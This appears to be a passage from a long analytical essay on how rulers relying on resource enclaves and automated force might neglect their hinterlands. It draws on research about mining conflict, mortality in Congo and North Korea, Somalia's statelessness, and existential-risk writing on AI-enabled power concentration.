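Rebels can reach minerals in the ground more easily than offshore oil. *This mine is mine!* (Berman, Couttenier, Rohner and Thoenig, 2017) examines mining and violence across Africa from 1997 to 2010. It divides the continent into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and records which of 14 minerals each square produced and whether it had any violence, including riots and protests, in each year. It then tracks how violence in each mining square changed with the world price of its main mineral, accounting for anything that affected the whole country in a given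 year.

A rise of one standard deviation in mineral prices increased the probability of violence in a mining area from 16.9 to 22.5 per cent. By one estimate, the long rise in these prices over the period accounted for between 14 and 24 per cent of the average level of violence in African countries.

Violence also spread from the mines. When prices rose for minerals in a rebel group's ethnic homeland, the group tended to fight more outside it. Using records of who won each battle, Berman and colleagues also estimated that capturing a mining area tripled a group's later fighting. That estimate could be too high, because a group that can capture a mine may already be getting stronger for other reasons, but both results suggest that minerals help rebels pay for wars elsewhere.

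For a ruler with twenty sites, losing one may endanger the other nineteen. Machines might limit the damage, because the ruler could switch off a captured mine that had no miners, leaving the rebels with nobody to tax. The rebels could still demand money not to attack a mine. In 2003–04 the mining company AngloGold Ashanti gave financial and logistical support to a rebel group that controlled a gold district in eastern Congo, where the company wanted to explore.

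The violence was mostly associated with foreign-owned mines. Foreign companies that followed codes of social responsibility saw less violence, as did those operating in less corrupt countries. International schemes to trace minerals and publish payments also seem to have reduced the risk. A regime that depended on selling minerals abroad might therefore have to accept some outside supervision or find buyers who didn't ask for it.

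### What the lasting cases had in common

| Case | Sites and corridors | Foreign support | Payments | Organised rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | Mostly offshore, with short corridors | Cuban troops until 1991, oil companies throughout | Oil money for the army and elite | UNITA, until 2002 | Same party in power since 1975 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Offshore fields and walled compounds | Moroccan guards, American companies | Oil money for a small elite | None inside the country | Obiang in power since 1979 |
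| Niger Delta | Wells and long pipelines among villages | Foreign oil companies | Stipends for militants from 2009 | Several loose armed groups | Calmer after 2009, attacks again in 2016 |
| Syria | Cities joined by long roads, most oil lost | Russia and Iran, both distracted by 2024 | Conscripts on about $40 a month | HTS, with its own government | Fell in December 2024 |
| Mali | Mines and towns joined by long roads | Africa Corps, Turkish drones | Mining rights for Russian escorts | JNIM and Tuareg separatists | Still in power under blockade in October 2026 |

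Isolated sites and short corridors probably matter most, because they help a ruler survive other problems. Angola's government had a much more dangerous rival than Nigeria's did, but UNITA couldn't steal offshore oil or block a road to it, and the oil money paid for the government's soldiers and weapons. Equatorial Guinea also had offshore oil, but the country is so small and had so little organised opposition that Obiang might have stayed in power even with worse geography.

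Foreign support was important to every regime in the table, but depending on it was most dangerous when the regime couldn't pay its own army. Angola's government survived after Cuban troops left in 1991, but Assad's regime couldn't replace Iran's officers in time.

Five cases can't establish a rule, especially when several conditions occur together. A rich ruler can afford to pay soldiers, attract foreign friends and buy off rivals, so the apparent effect of each condition may be the effect of money. The Niger Delta is also only one region of a country that holds elections, and its troubles never threatened to bring down the whole government.

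The imagined country has three oil and gas fields, but its six mines and most of its other sites are on land, and its corridors run for 1,500 kilometres. If people outside the guarded areas organised, the country would have more in common with Mali than with Angola. Its ruler might still last a long time by paying local armed groups, but that would be a return to indirect rule.

### What machines would change

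Machines would remove the problem that Syria's officers had with Khouli. Soldiers need salaries that keep up with inflation, and they can bribe their way out of service, change into civilian clothes, or flee because the next post has fled. None of this applies to a sensor post. If Assad had owned machines that could defend Damascus on his orders, his commanders' decision not to fight would have mattered less, and he could probably have held the city for longer.

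They wouldn't end corruption, though. One former army logistics serviceman told Reuters that he had seen officers steal and sell generators and fuel, and Giustozzi's sources described senior officers stealing weapons. Officers who could no longer sell leave to soldiers could still sell drone batteries. Software could track stocks more reliably than commanders report them, but only if the people who check the records are honest.

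Guarded sites also need supply routes for fuel and parts. Mali's drones can attack fighters near its roads but haven't reopened them. Solar panels could charge small machines at a remote site and reduce the number of fuel convoys, but motors, chips and ammunition would still have to be brought in. A ruler could store several years' worth at each site, which would help in a blockade like Bamako's. That blockade is hard to withstand because a city of millions uses up fuel every day, whereas a mine with no people in it could go much longer without deliveries.

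In the model of Andersen and colleagues, machines that guarded onshore wells better would lower *d*, the share of oil that rebels steal. In the earlier example, halving *d* to 5 per cent raises the threshold from one-half to one, so a price rise would never help the rebels more than the government, even if all the oil were on land. But cheap drones could help rebels too. If each dollar bought them twice as much fighting capacity, so that *g* rose from 19 to 38, the threshold would fall back to about 0.51, which would cancel almost all of the ruler's gain from better guarding.

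Foreign patrons could become even more important. Russia repaired about 20 of Syria's fighter jets but let them fly only on its orders. It also controlled one army corps so tightly that the defence ministry couldn't move a truck from it without Russian approval. A state that supplied robots, software updates and satellite links could have the same control over every site at once. It could abandon the ruler by stopping the updates, without withdrawing any troops.

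A ruler who built his own machines would still have to decide who controls them. One of Giustozzi's interviewees said the Assad family wanted to get rid of Suhail al-Hassan, who commanded one of their best divisions, because they disliked seeing a strong and popular officer outside the family. Russia protected him. Dividing control among rivals makes a takeover harder, but Syria's divided chain of command also made its army worse at fighting. Giving one person all the codes avoids that problem until the person dies, falls ill or loses them.

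Control by one person could also make the end much more sudden. Syria's soldiers gave up one post after another over eleven days, long enough for a patron to have sent help. An army of machines might be much less likely to collapse, but a stolen code or a shared software fault could stop every machine within minutes.

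## What happens to the people left outside

More people can die in a region that loses its clinics and roads than in a region at war, and most of them die of ordinary diseases.

### How neglect kills

Measles spreads so easily that about 95 per cent of people need to be immune to stop it. The vaccine has to stay cold from the factory to the child, so a district needs a fridge, fuel, a nurse and some record of who has been born. If one of these is missing for a few years, the number of unprotected children grows, and an outbreak then reaches most of them at once. Measles kills perhaps one or two patients in 1,000 in a rich country, but it can kill one in ten among malnourished children in crowded places.

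Most of the other major causes of death are cheap to treat if care comes quickly. Severe malaria can kill a child a day or two after the fever starts, and a woman who bleeds heavily after giving birth can die within two hours. A family that lives two days' walk from a clinic would usually arrive too late. The harm from a failing water system builds more slowly. When the pump breaks or the chlorine runs out, people go back to the river and children get diarrhoea again and again. This stops them from absorbing enough food, so they are weaker when they catch measles or pneumonia.

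A bad harvest turns into a famine if nobody can bring grain in, or if the people who need it can't pay. Lack of protection makes this more likely. Gunmen at roadblocks make food more expensive to move, and farmers who fear a raid plant less or abandon the crop, so a few murders can lead to many deaths from hunger.

### Counting the dead in Congo

In February 2000 the New York Times reported that the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had begun in August 1998, had killed 100,000 people. According to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Mortality surveys in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation with staff in the east of the country, had reason to think this was far too low. The IRC ran five mortality surveys between 2000 and 2007.

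In *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues describe the fifth survey, which covered more of the country than any earlier one. They chose 35 health zones, nearly all at random, then 20 villages or streets in each zone and 20 households in each village or street, 14,000 in all. In each household, local nurses asked a senior woman, where possible, who lived there, who had been born or had died since the start of 2006, and what had caused each death.

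Over those 16 months, 2.2 people in every 1,000 died each month, compared with an average of 1.4 in sub-Saharan Africa. In a population of about 60 million, the difference comes to roughly 767,000 deaths. Coghlan and colleagues worked region by region and estimated 727,000, with a plausible range from 522,000 to 1.05 million.

Violence caused 14 of the nearly 2,900 deaths that the nurses recorded, or 0.4 per cent. In the eastern conflict zone, the share of deaths caused by violence had fallen from 11.1 per cent in the first survey to 0.6 per cent in the fifth. Fever and malaria, diarrhoea, chest infections, tuberculosis and the illnesses of newborn babies caused more than half of all deaths. Children under five were 19 per cent of the population and 47 per cent of the dead. The worst zone was Ankoro, in the south-east, where 7.1 people in 1,000 died each month and measles caused about 15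 per cent of the deaths. The causes of death are approximate, because the nurses relied on what relatives told them.

Fighting can cause many deaths even when few people die violently, because it empties clinics and leaves fields abandoned. Coghlan, Brennan and colleagues (2006), reporting on the fourth survey, estimated that the death rate would have fallen almost to normal without the effects of violence. The fifth survey fits this less well, because zones with violent deaths no longer had higher death rates than other zones. In a central region that had been calm for years, the monthly death rate had risen from 1.5 to 2.1 per 1,000, and one of the worst zones was in territory the government had held throughout the war. The only region to improve was the unstable east, which had received most of the peacekeepers and aid. Peace alone apparently did little to lower death rates where people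 still had no clinic.

### Why the total is disputed

The IRC combined the five surveys and estimated that 5.4 million more people died between August 1998 and April 2007 than would normally have died, 2.1 million of them after the war formally ended.

African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010) summarises the two main objections that the Human Security Report, a Canadian research project on war deaths, made to the IRC's estimates. First, the first two surveys covered only the east, and their samples were unrepresentative. The IRC also found child deaths rising sharply while another large household survey showed them slowly falling. Second, the IRC compared Congo with the average African country, although Congo was near the bottom of the region on almost every measure. With a higher and arguably more realistic baseline, the total from the last three surveys fell from over 2.8 million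 to under 900,000.

A small change in the baseline death rate greatly changes the estimate of extra deaths because researchers multiply it by tens of millions of people. If Congo's normal rate was 2.0 deaths per 1,000 people a month, the simple calculation for the fifth survey gives about 190,000 extra deaths instead of 767,000.

Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) agreed with the IRC on this point. The IRC had baseline death rates of 1.3 from the 1984 census and 1.2 from UNICEF for 1996, but used 1.5 in its earlier surveys to avoid exaggerating the war's death toll. In *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998-2004*, Kapend, Bijak and Hinde (2020) estimated a rate near 1.6 from the same census. They think it probably rose as the economy collapsed.

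The lowest estimate of the war's death toll, 0.2 million according to Kapend and colleagues, came from a different method. In *Overmortality in Congo (DRC) during the 1998-2004 Conflicts*, Lambert and Lohlé-Tart (2008) projected the population forward from a 1956 survey and the 1984 census, using UN estimates of births and deaths. About 25 million adults registered to vote in 2005–06, partly because the voter's card was the only identity document most of them could get. The projected adults matched these voters closely by age and sex, so Lambert and Lohlé-Tart concluded that the war couldn't have killed four million people.

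The match is impressive, but the voter roll lists only adults. A three-year-old who died of measles in 2001 would have been about seven in 2005, so the death would not affect the roll. Lambert and Lohlé-Tart also withheld their population totals at the European Commission's request, which makes their work hard to check.

Kapend and colleagues used the census and three household surveys to estimate that between 1 and 1.9 million more people died from 1998 to 2007 than would have without the war. This seems the most reasonable estimate to use, since they try to show how uncertain it is.

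The dispute over the baseline is about how many deaths to blame on the war. If people in Congo were already dying at a rate of 2.0 per 1,000 a month before the war, then the war caused fewer of the deaths and something else caused more. With 60 million people, the gap between baselines of 1.4 and 2.0 comes to about 430,000 deaths a year. Poverty explains part of that gap, but Mobutu's official spending on health had also fallen to zero. The Human Security Report's criticism therefore weakens the case that the war was extraordinarily deadly and, if anything, strengthens the case that neglect was extraordinarily deadly.

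*Are Wars Becoming Less Lethal* (African Arguments, 2010) reports the same project's argument that national death rates fall during many long wars because better health care saves more people than the fighting kills. If so, a ruler who closes clinics could do more harm than one who fights a small war and keeps them open.

### North Korea's eastern provinces

Congo's government could hardly have run a good health service even if it had wanted to. North Korea's government, by contrast, had fed its cities for about 50 years through a public distribution system that sold workers grain at a very low price. In the early 1990s the Soviet Union and China cut most of the subsidised food and oil they sent, and harvests fell because farms had little fuel or fertiliser.

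Natsios (1999), a former US aid official, claims in *The Politics of Famine in North Korea* that the government "triaged" four eastern provinces and stopped sending them food in 1994 because the western provinces mattered more to its survival. In the north-east, rations became irregular after 1992 and practically ended in the summer of 1994, apart from two or three days' food on each of six national holidays a year. On this account, the famine began there two years earlier than in the west. From 1996 the state fed mainly the capital, workers in critical industries and party officials.

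The evidence comes from refugees, defectors, traders and UN staff. In one survey of 440 refugees, 5.7 per cent of people in North Hamgyong, in North Korea's far north-east, relied mainly on state rations, while 39 per cent relied on markets. The economist Marcus Noland found that some provinces received no state grain while officials and the capital kept their privileges.

None of this proves that anybody decided to cut off the east. Refugees knew that the food had stopped, but few could have known why. The eastern provinces are mountainous, and their mines and factories used to send goods west in return for rice. Natsios acknowledges that this exchange collapsed when industry did. The government also had less grain to send. It had cut farm families' ration from 167 kilograms a person to 107, so farmers hid their crops, and about half of the 1996 maize harvest went missing. In 1999 Natsios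 dated the decision to cut off the east to 1994, but the Wilson Center's *How did the North Korean famine happen* reports him dating it to 1995 and saying that the region got no deliveries for two and a half years.

The North Korean government clearly favoured some people over others. It may have cut off the east on purpose, or the east may have been the last region supplied when the grain ran out. Either way, the leadership had choices. Haggard and Noland (2007), in *Famine in North Korea*, think it could have avoided the famine by importing food commercially or asking for help sooner.

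Estimates of deaths in North Korea's mid-1990s famine differ by roughly a factor of ten. The government's figure was about 250,000, according to Facts and Details' *North Korean Government, Food Aid and the Famine in the Mid 1990s*. *Demographic Changes in North Korea* (Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, 2012) compares the 1993 and 2008 censuses and estimates 240,000 to 420,000. Haggard and Noland estimate 600,000 to 1 million, or 3 to 5 per cent of the population. Natsios estimates 2 to 3 million.

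The highest estimates of the death toll rely partly on data from refugees. In the households covered by the survey of 440 refugees, an average of 4.3 per cent of people died each year from 1995 to 1997, compared with 0.55 per cent nationally in the 1993 census. If the same rate had held for all 22 million North Koreans, there would have been about 2.5 million extra deaths over the three years. But most of these refugees came from the hardest-hit province, and families in trouble were more likely to leave, so the true total was probably much lower.

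The state stopped feeding the eastern provinces but went on controlling them, which was probably worse for the residents than if it had left altogether. The police stayed, and people needed permission to travel, which made it harder to go and look for food. In 1995 the secret police uncovered a planned coup by officers in Hamhung, the city that Natsios says suffered most.

### Turkmenistan's hospitals

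Turkmenistan's government withdrew health care in peacetime, although it had money from large natural gas exports. In 2004 President Saparmurat Niyazov dismissed about 15,000 nurses, midwives and other health workers and replaced them with army conscripts. Early in 2005 he ordered the closure of hospitals outside the capital, Ashgabat. The BBC reported that he said people who fell ill could come to the capital. From Dashoguz, in the north, that meant a journey of about 450 kilometres across a desert.

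It's unclear how thoroughly officials carried out the order, and some large provincial hospitals apparently stayed open. *The effects of dictatorship on health* (Rechel and McKee, 2007) describes a government that denied outbreaks and kept health data secret, so nobody has a credible estimate of how many people died.

Niyazov had meanwhile covered Ashgabat in white marble and put up a golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun. Lack of money is therefore a poor excuse for the closures, which are one of the clearest recent examples of a ruler choosing to leave people without a service. The state also kept informers in the provinces and sent teachers and children into the fields to pick cotton. So the hospital closures fit the definition of neglect, but his rule over the countryside as a whole was closer to predation. After Niyazov died in December 2006, his successor, Gurbanguly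 Berdimuhamedow, who had been health minister when the hospitals closed, promised to improve health care.

### Was Somalia better off without a state?

All these governments harmed people in some way, so people might do better if a bad government disappeared completely. The economist Peter Leeson tested this in *Better off stateless* (2007). Somalia's central government collapsed in January 1991, and he compared 18 measures of welfare from its last five years with the same measures for 2000–2005. Fourteen had improved.

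| Measure | 1985–90 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| One-year-olds vaccinated against measles | 30% | 40% |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 13% | 7.5% |

Leeson argues that Somalis gained from losing Siad Barre's government because it had been so predatory. It had taken people's land, bombed its own cities, and spent very little on health or schools. After it fell, herders sold livestock abroad, companies built cheap telephone networks, and clan elders settled disputes under customary law. Leeson wasn't claiming that having no government is better than having a good one.

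The figures are rough, since nobody had taken a usable census for decades. Some of the gains came from outside, as UN agencies organised much of the vaccination and Somalis abroad sent home hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The north-west, Somaliland, had formed its own government. Leeson's comparison also jumps from 1990 to 2000, leaving out the famine of 1991–92, which probably killed more than 200,000 people as militias looted grain and blocked aid.

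In July 2011, after two seasons of rain had failed across the Horn of Africa, the UN declared a new famine in parts of southern Somalia. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an American famine-warning network, estimated that about 258,000 more people died between October 2010 and April 2012 than would otherwise have died. About 133,000 of them were children under five, roughly one in ten of the children that age in southern and central Somalia.

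Kenya and Ethiopia had the same drought as Somalia but no famine. Southern Somalia was mostly under al-Shabaab, a jihadist group that had forced out many aid agencies, and American anti-terrorism law made the rest afraid to work there. The famine followed an Ethiopian invasion in 2006 and years of foreign-backed war, so a defender of Leeson could fairly say it didn't test what happens when people are left alone. But people without a state can't stop other states from invading or a group like al-Shabaab from taking over.

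Leeson's result could still be right for ordinary years. A population may gain a little each year from the end of a predatory government and lose far more in a year when the rains fail, because no one is responsible for buying and moving grain. A comparison of two calm periods would not include that loss.

### People who fled to the hills

Scott thinks many people in Southeast Asia left their states deliberately, whereas Somalis didn't vote to abolish theirs. He writes about an upland region of some 2.5 million square kilometres, from Vietnam to north-eastern India, where about 100 million people from minority groups live. He argues that over two thousand years their ancestors fled slavery, conscription, taxes and epidemics in the valley kingdoms. They moved often, scattered their houses and planted crops that tax collectors found hard to seize. *Repelling states*, an economics paper, supports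 his view, arguing that such societies kept states out for thousands of years through where they lived, how they farmed and what they believed.

The historian Victor Lieberman disagrees with much of this. In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia* (2010), he complains that Scott used no sources in Burmese and cited only four of more than 10,000 royal orders available in translation. He found very few documented cases of people fleeing a Southeast Asian lowland kingdom for the hills. Many of the hill peoples came from China, and the large migrations happened only in the late nineteenth century. Lieberman also points out that stateless societies have often been very violent. Hill groups raided each other for slaves and kept many of the captives themselves.

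Some people certainly fled, and some hill peoples moved away from Chinese armies. The disagreement is largely about how much of the region's history flight explains. Even if Scott is right, his evidence is of little use for understanding a modern hinterland. He warns that his argument makes little sense after 1945, because roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills.

Scott's runaways also differ from people whose government abandons them. The runaways chose where to go and farmed in a way that needed nothing from the valleys. If a government abandons a town of 50,000 people, they are living where the jobs used to be. They probably have no fields and don't know how to grow hill rice, and they depend on pumps and trucks. The ruler in the imagined country would mostly be abandoning townspeople like these.

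### Somebody else usually governs

Land that a government leaves rarely stays ungoverned for long. Much of rural Mali now lives under JNIM, the jihadist group whose fuel blockade has strained Bamako. Mahamadou Bassirou Tangara warns in *Governing Under JNIM in Mali* (2026) against simple explanations of the war, which also involves separatist rebels and village self-defence militias.

JNIM often gains control of a village by surrounding it until the elders agree to terms. The terms usually impose an annual religious tax on crops and animals, require women to cover their hair, and ban music and helping the army. The group then lifts the siege. Most state schools in these areas close or switch to religious teaching. Women lose much of their freedom to trade and travel.

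JNIM also provides some things that the state didn't. Its travelling judges settle disputes quickly and are said to take fewer bribes than the official courts. In the flooded grasslands of the Niger river, local notables used to charge herders heavily for pasture. The jihadists cut the fees, which won them support among poorer herders. In many places they have let clinics and aid workers operate on certain conditions. Villagers also remain in danger from the army and its Russian partners, who have killed hundreds of civilians they suspected of supporting the group.

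A herder who pays less for grass and a girl who has lost her school would disagree about whether these villagers are better governed than before, and few people can answer a researcher freely. The important point for a neglectful ruler is that the group now has taxpayers, recruits and informers across a large area, which it didn't have when it was a few hundred men in the bush.

Aid organisations also take over the work of governments. South Sudan has earned most of its revenue from oil since independence in 2011, yet foreign donors have paid for most of its clinics and aid groups have run many of them. This let the government spend its money on soldiers and patronage while others provided services such as childhood vaccination. Aid may therefore make neglect less deadly but also easier for rulers.

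Relying on donors is risky because they answer to voters elsewhere. In April 2025 Save the Children reported that at least five children and three adults with cholera had died in eastern South Sudan while walking for hours in the heat to reach treatment. American aid cuts had closed seven of the 27 health centres the charity supported in the area. The patients could not vote on the cuts, and their own government didn't step in.

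### Could the excluded trade among themselves?

Many economists would say that people shut out of an automated economy don't have to be destitute. Machines that make everything cheaply in the enclaves don't take away the skills of the people outside. Farmers still want clothes and tailors still want food, so they can go on working for each other. They may gain nothing from the machines, but by trading with one another they should be able to live about as well as they did before.

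Some would go further and argue that the enclaves might keep buying from the hinterland. David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the better one can't do everything at once. The economist Noah Smith applied this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), arguing that as long as computing power is limited, owners will use it where it is most valuable and pay people to do the rest. The weaker claim doesn't depend on such trade, so it is harder to refute.

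If the enclaves stop buying from people outside, those people may lose more than the value of the sales, because that money may have paid for things they needed to produce goods for each other. Suppose the average person in a region earns $1,000 a year, $800 from neighbours and $200 from selling to the enclaves. On the argument above, income would fall to $800, but it could fall further. A farmer who can no longer buy $100 of imported fertiliser might see a hectare's yield drop from 2.5 tonnes of maize to 1. At $300 a tonne, the farmer saves $100 and loses $450. The same applies to pump parts, diesel and antibiotics.

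The argument depends on people keeping their land, which they can't farm if the ruler or an expanding automated economy takes it. They also need energy, and Smith himself worried that AI could bid up the price of energy and land until people couldn't afford them. They need water, which a ruler can divert upstream to cool a power plant or data centre without visiting the villages below. They need tools, and few poor regions make their own pumps or engines. They also need enough safety to make planting worthwhile, since Olson's roving bandits would take whatever they saved.

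North Korea in the 1990s gives some support to the optimists. When the rations stopped, people who had lived under central planning for decades started trading. Farmers planted secret plots on steep mountainsides, and 300 to 350 markets appeared. By one South Korean government estimate, these supplied 60 to 70 per cent of the food people ate. In Natsios's account, those who died were mainly people who couldn't grow food or make anything to exchange for it. An industrial worker's monthly wage bought about one kilogram of maize, so a miner with no plot and nothing to trade couldn't buy enough to live on. The markets saved many lives, but they couldn't replace the fertiliser and fuel that the farms had lost.

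Somalia did better in its good years partly because its economy was open. Somalis sold goats and cattle across the Gulf of Aden, imported telephone equipment and lived on money from relatives abroad. In the imagined country, the ruler holds both ports and could block this kind of trade.

Even if a hinterland met all the conditions, a nervous ruler might keep out the tools and supplies people there needed to look after themselves, because they could also be used to make weapons. A workshop that can repair a pump can probably build a drone, and bomb-makers use fertiliser. Nigeria's authorities restricted fertiliser in the north-east for that reason during the war with Boko Haram, and farmers there lost part of their harvests.

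## How catastrophic it would be

People call something a catastrophe because it kills many people, takes away their freedom, lasts for generations or leaves them unable to recover. A disaster can be severe by one of these measures and mild by another. Somalia's famine of 2010–12 killed about a quarter of a million people, but it ended within two years and the survivors could plant again. A well-fed population that could never again remove its ruler might suffer hardly any extra deaths.

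Deaths from neglect are hard to compare with a massacre because they build up slowly. Suppose abandoning the imagined country's hinterland added 0.6 deaths a month per 1,000 people, the gap between the two baselines that researchers dispute for Congo. That would be about 288,000 extra deaths a year among 40 million people. If another ruler killed a tenth of the population in one campaign, 4 million people would die, and deaths from neglect would pass that total in the fourteenth year. But the rate would probably change long before then, because some people would emigrate and others would organise their own clinics.

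### What Ord means by an existential catastrophe

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) focuses mainly on recovery. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. One type is the enforced dystopia, such as a totalitarian state that gains control of the whole world.

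An enforced dystopia can be an existential catastrophe even if it doesn't last forever. Ord's test, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, is based on humanity's prospects when the regime ends. If humanity is by then much more likely to go extinct or collapse than to fulfil its potential, the regime was an existential catastrophe. If people still have all their chances, it was a "dark age". Five centuries of neglect could therefore be a dark age, while a shorter regime that left the survivors unable to rebuild could be an existential catastrophe.

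Ord leaves the threshold vague, saying only that the greater part of our potential must be gone. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes "the vast majority" instead. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares definitions based on lost potential with those based on lost expected value. If neglect cut humanity's chance of an excellent future from one in two to one in fifty, its potential would strictly still exist, because that future would still be possible, but 96 per cent of the expected value would be gone. Ord would probably count this case too, since his definition includes cases with a remote chance of recovery.

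Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a handful of people use AI to make all the important decisions. They might seize a government, grow so rich that governments no longer matter, or make it hard for everyone else to understand what is going on. Hadshar worries most about these happening together. She thinks the result could be tyranny, but that even a kind ruler would leave most people with no say and narrow the range of values that shape the future. She asks readers to imagine that the Victorians' moral blind spots had become permanent policy. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, though Hadshar admits that her reasoning about specific harms feels "more brittle" than the plain intuition that such power is wrong.

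### Neglect and three alternatives

The table compares neglect with three other things a ruler with automated force could do. The entries are rough judgements for a ruler who controls one country.

| Outcome | Deaths | Loss of freedom | How long it lasts | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | High, mostly from disease and hunger, over many years | No say over the country, but some freedom in daily life | Until the guards fail or a rival steps in | Fair at first, falling as skills disappear |
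| Total surveillance and control | Anywhere from few to millions | Nearly complete | Possibly longest, because the ruler sees every plot | Poor |
| Clearing | Highest and fastest if the ruler kills, lower if he expels | Total for the dead, severe for refugees | Permanent for the dead | Poor, and only for survivors |
| Paternal ruler | Low, perhaps lower than today | No political freedom, wide private freedom | As long as every successor stays generous | Fair, because people are healthy and educated |

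Much depends on the ruler's character. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, but a state with total control might kill hardly anyone. 80,000 Hours suggests that rulers certain of keeping power might have less reason to torture dissidents or censor speech, although spite and fanaticism would remain. This security would do less for people in a neglected hinterland, because a ruler saves money by closing a prison but has to spend money to reopen a clinic.

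Paternal rule would cause the fewest deaths, and many people might not notice what they had lost. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes elections in which the candidate offering the nicest material benefits wins, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment and shape what voters believe. Whether this is a catastrophe depends partly on whether political power is valuable in itself. People who value it only as protection against tyranny would have no complaint if a ruler could guarantee everyone's welfare permanently, but no ruler has ever been able to bind his successors to such a guarantee.

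### Why neglect might be the milder fate

People outside the enclaves could speak their own language, practise their religion, choose a headman and argue about politics without surveillance. Thousands of communities would live by different rules, which would preserve some of the variety of values that Hadshar fears losing. Their freedom would depend on who took control, as Malian villagers found under JNIM.

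The stronger reason to think neglect is milder is that society could recover from it. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of a 2008 essay by the economist Bryan Caplan, past totalitarian regimes ended in two ways. Foreign armies defeated them, or a successor relaxed the system after the leader died, partly because people had learned that life was better elsewhere. A neglectful regime is vulnerable to both, and it also lets opponents organise where nobody is watching. If the ruler's heirs fell out or the machines broke down, tens of millions of people on the land around the mines would already be running their own affairs. They might even cope better than the subjects of a paternal ruler, who would go hungry if the machines that fed them stopped.

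But this ability to recover would shrink. After thirty years without universities, the youngest locally trained engineers would be in their fifties. People could still farm and trade, but they might be unable to run a power station if they captured one.

### Why it might not be

People in the hinterland would be free only in matters the ruler doesn't care about. A village could choose its headman, but the people in the enclaves would decide what AI systems and weapons to build and how to use the resources of space. 80,000 Hours suggests that whoever leads in AI might claim those resources first and keep them indefinitely, though it is unsure whether such an advantage exists. If it exists, a few people would decide most of what humanity ever does.

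Ord compares this kind of loss to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the long-term result can be catastrophic. He also dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the damage takes much longer to arrive. For neglect, that point would come when nobody could catch up with the ruler's technology, which might be years before the first clinic closed.

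The ruler could also end the neglect whenever he liked. Drones that had guarded mines for forty years could start enforcing a curfew the next morning. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On that view, people in the hinterland are hardly freer than people under constant surveillance. That seems too strong as an account of daily life, since most of us would much prefer to live in the hinterland. The view is more persuasive about recovery, because people can't rely on a rebuilding effort that needs the ruler's permission.

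Both arguments could be right in different circumstances. If foreign governments have technology as good as the ruler's, the regime will probably end one day, and it matters a great deal that the people outside the guarded sites are still alive and organised. If only the ruler has such technology, their survival does much less to preserve humanity's potential.

### How neglect could turn into clearing

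The argument that neglect is the milder fate also assumes that the ruler will keep leaving people alone. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, modelled when governments kill civilians in large numbers and tested the model with data on countries and ethnic groups. They predict more mass killing where natural resources bring in large rents, the population is polarised, labour is unproductive, and institutions limit how unequally the winners can share the rents.

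Automation would make two of these conditions worse, since a ruler would earn more from sites and less from people. The condition about sharing makes neglect look safer. A government that must divide oil money by group size gains by making the other group smaller, but a ruler who gives the hinterland nothing lacks that motive. He would gain that motive if foreign donors made him promise every resident a fixed annual payment.

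Rulers could drive people out when the enclaves need their land, water or energy, as Sudan's paramilitaries did on oil land. For this to happen on a large scale, the enclaves' needs would have to grow enormously, and the cheapest supplies would have to be where people live. At the ratios of the UAE's solar and battery project, supplying 1,000 gigawatts of constant power, nearly a third of all the electricity the world uses now, would take about 100,000 square kilometres of panels. That is a fifth of the imagined country, and about 8 million people would live there if the population were spread evenly.

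Even then the ruler could put the panels in a desert or build nuclear plants. He could also pay people to leave. Giving 8 million people $10,000 each would cost $80 billion, while a year of that electricity would be worth over $400 billion at $50 a megawatt-hour. A ruler with even very modest scruples would pay them. A ruler without scruples would have no financial reason to pay unless a foreign buyer or a rival power made him. Small-scale clearing is more likely to happen over water, since farmers would have to move if the ruler diverted their river, even if no soldiers came to expel them.

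Rulers who abandon most of their people might kill them if that seemed easier than guarding against them. Peter Frase predicts something like this in *Four Futures* (2011). He argues that automation and scarce resources would make most people superfluous to the rich, who would fear revolt. The rich could buy people off, but demands would keep rising. They could hide in guarded enclaves, but the guards might one day fail. The remaining option is what he calls "the genocidal war of the rich against the poor". In a later book, which Szetela reviewed, he wrote that the poor would become "merely a danger and an inconvenience".

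Frase presents this as a thought experiment and doesn't claim that it is likely. He also borrows the economist Wassily Leontief's suggestion that workers might go the way of horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from 21.5 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, as Oxfam's *Book Review* recounts. But owners decided whether to breed horses or send them to slaughter, while people in a neglected hinterland would go on having children without anyone's permission, so their numbers wouldn't collapse simply because nobody needed their work.

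The costs also count against Frase's prediction, at least in the imagined country. Clearing a band 10 km deep on each side of its 1,500 km of corridors would empty 30,000 square kilometres, home to about 2.4 million people at average density. Human guards on the corridors would cost $150 million a year at the rates used earlier. If sabotage cost another $150 million and clearing the band halved both, the ruler would save $150 million a year, or about $60 for each person he expelled. If he sold $5 billion of exports a year, buyers could cancel that saving by cutting their purchases by 3 per cent. He would also create 2.4 million refugees with a grievance, some of them probably in camps just across a border, and Mobutu's fall began with camps like that.

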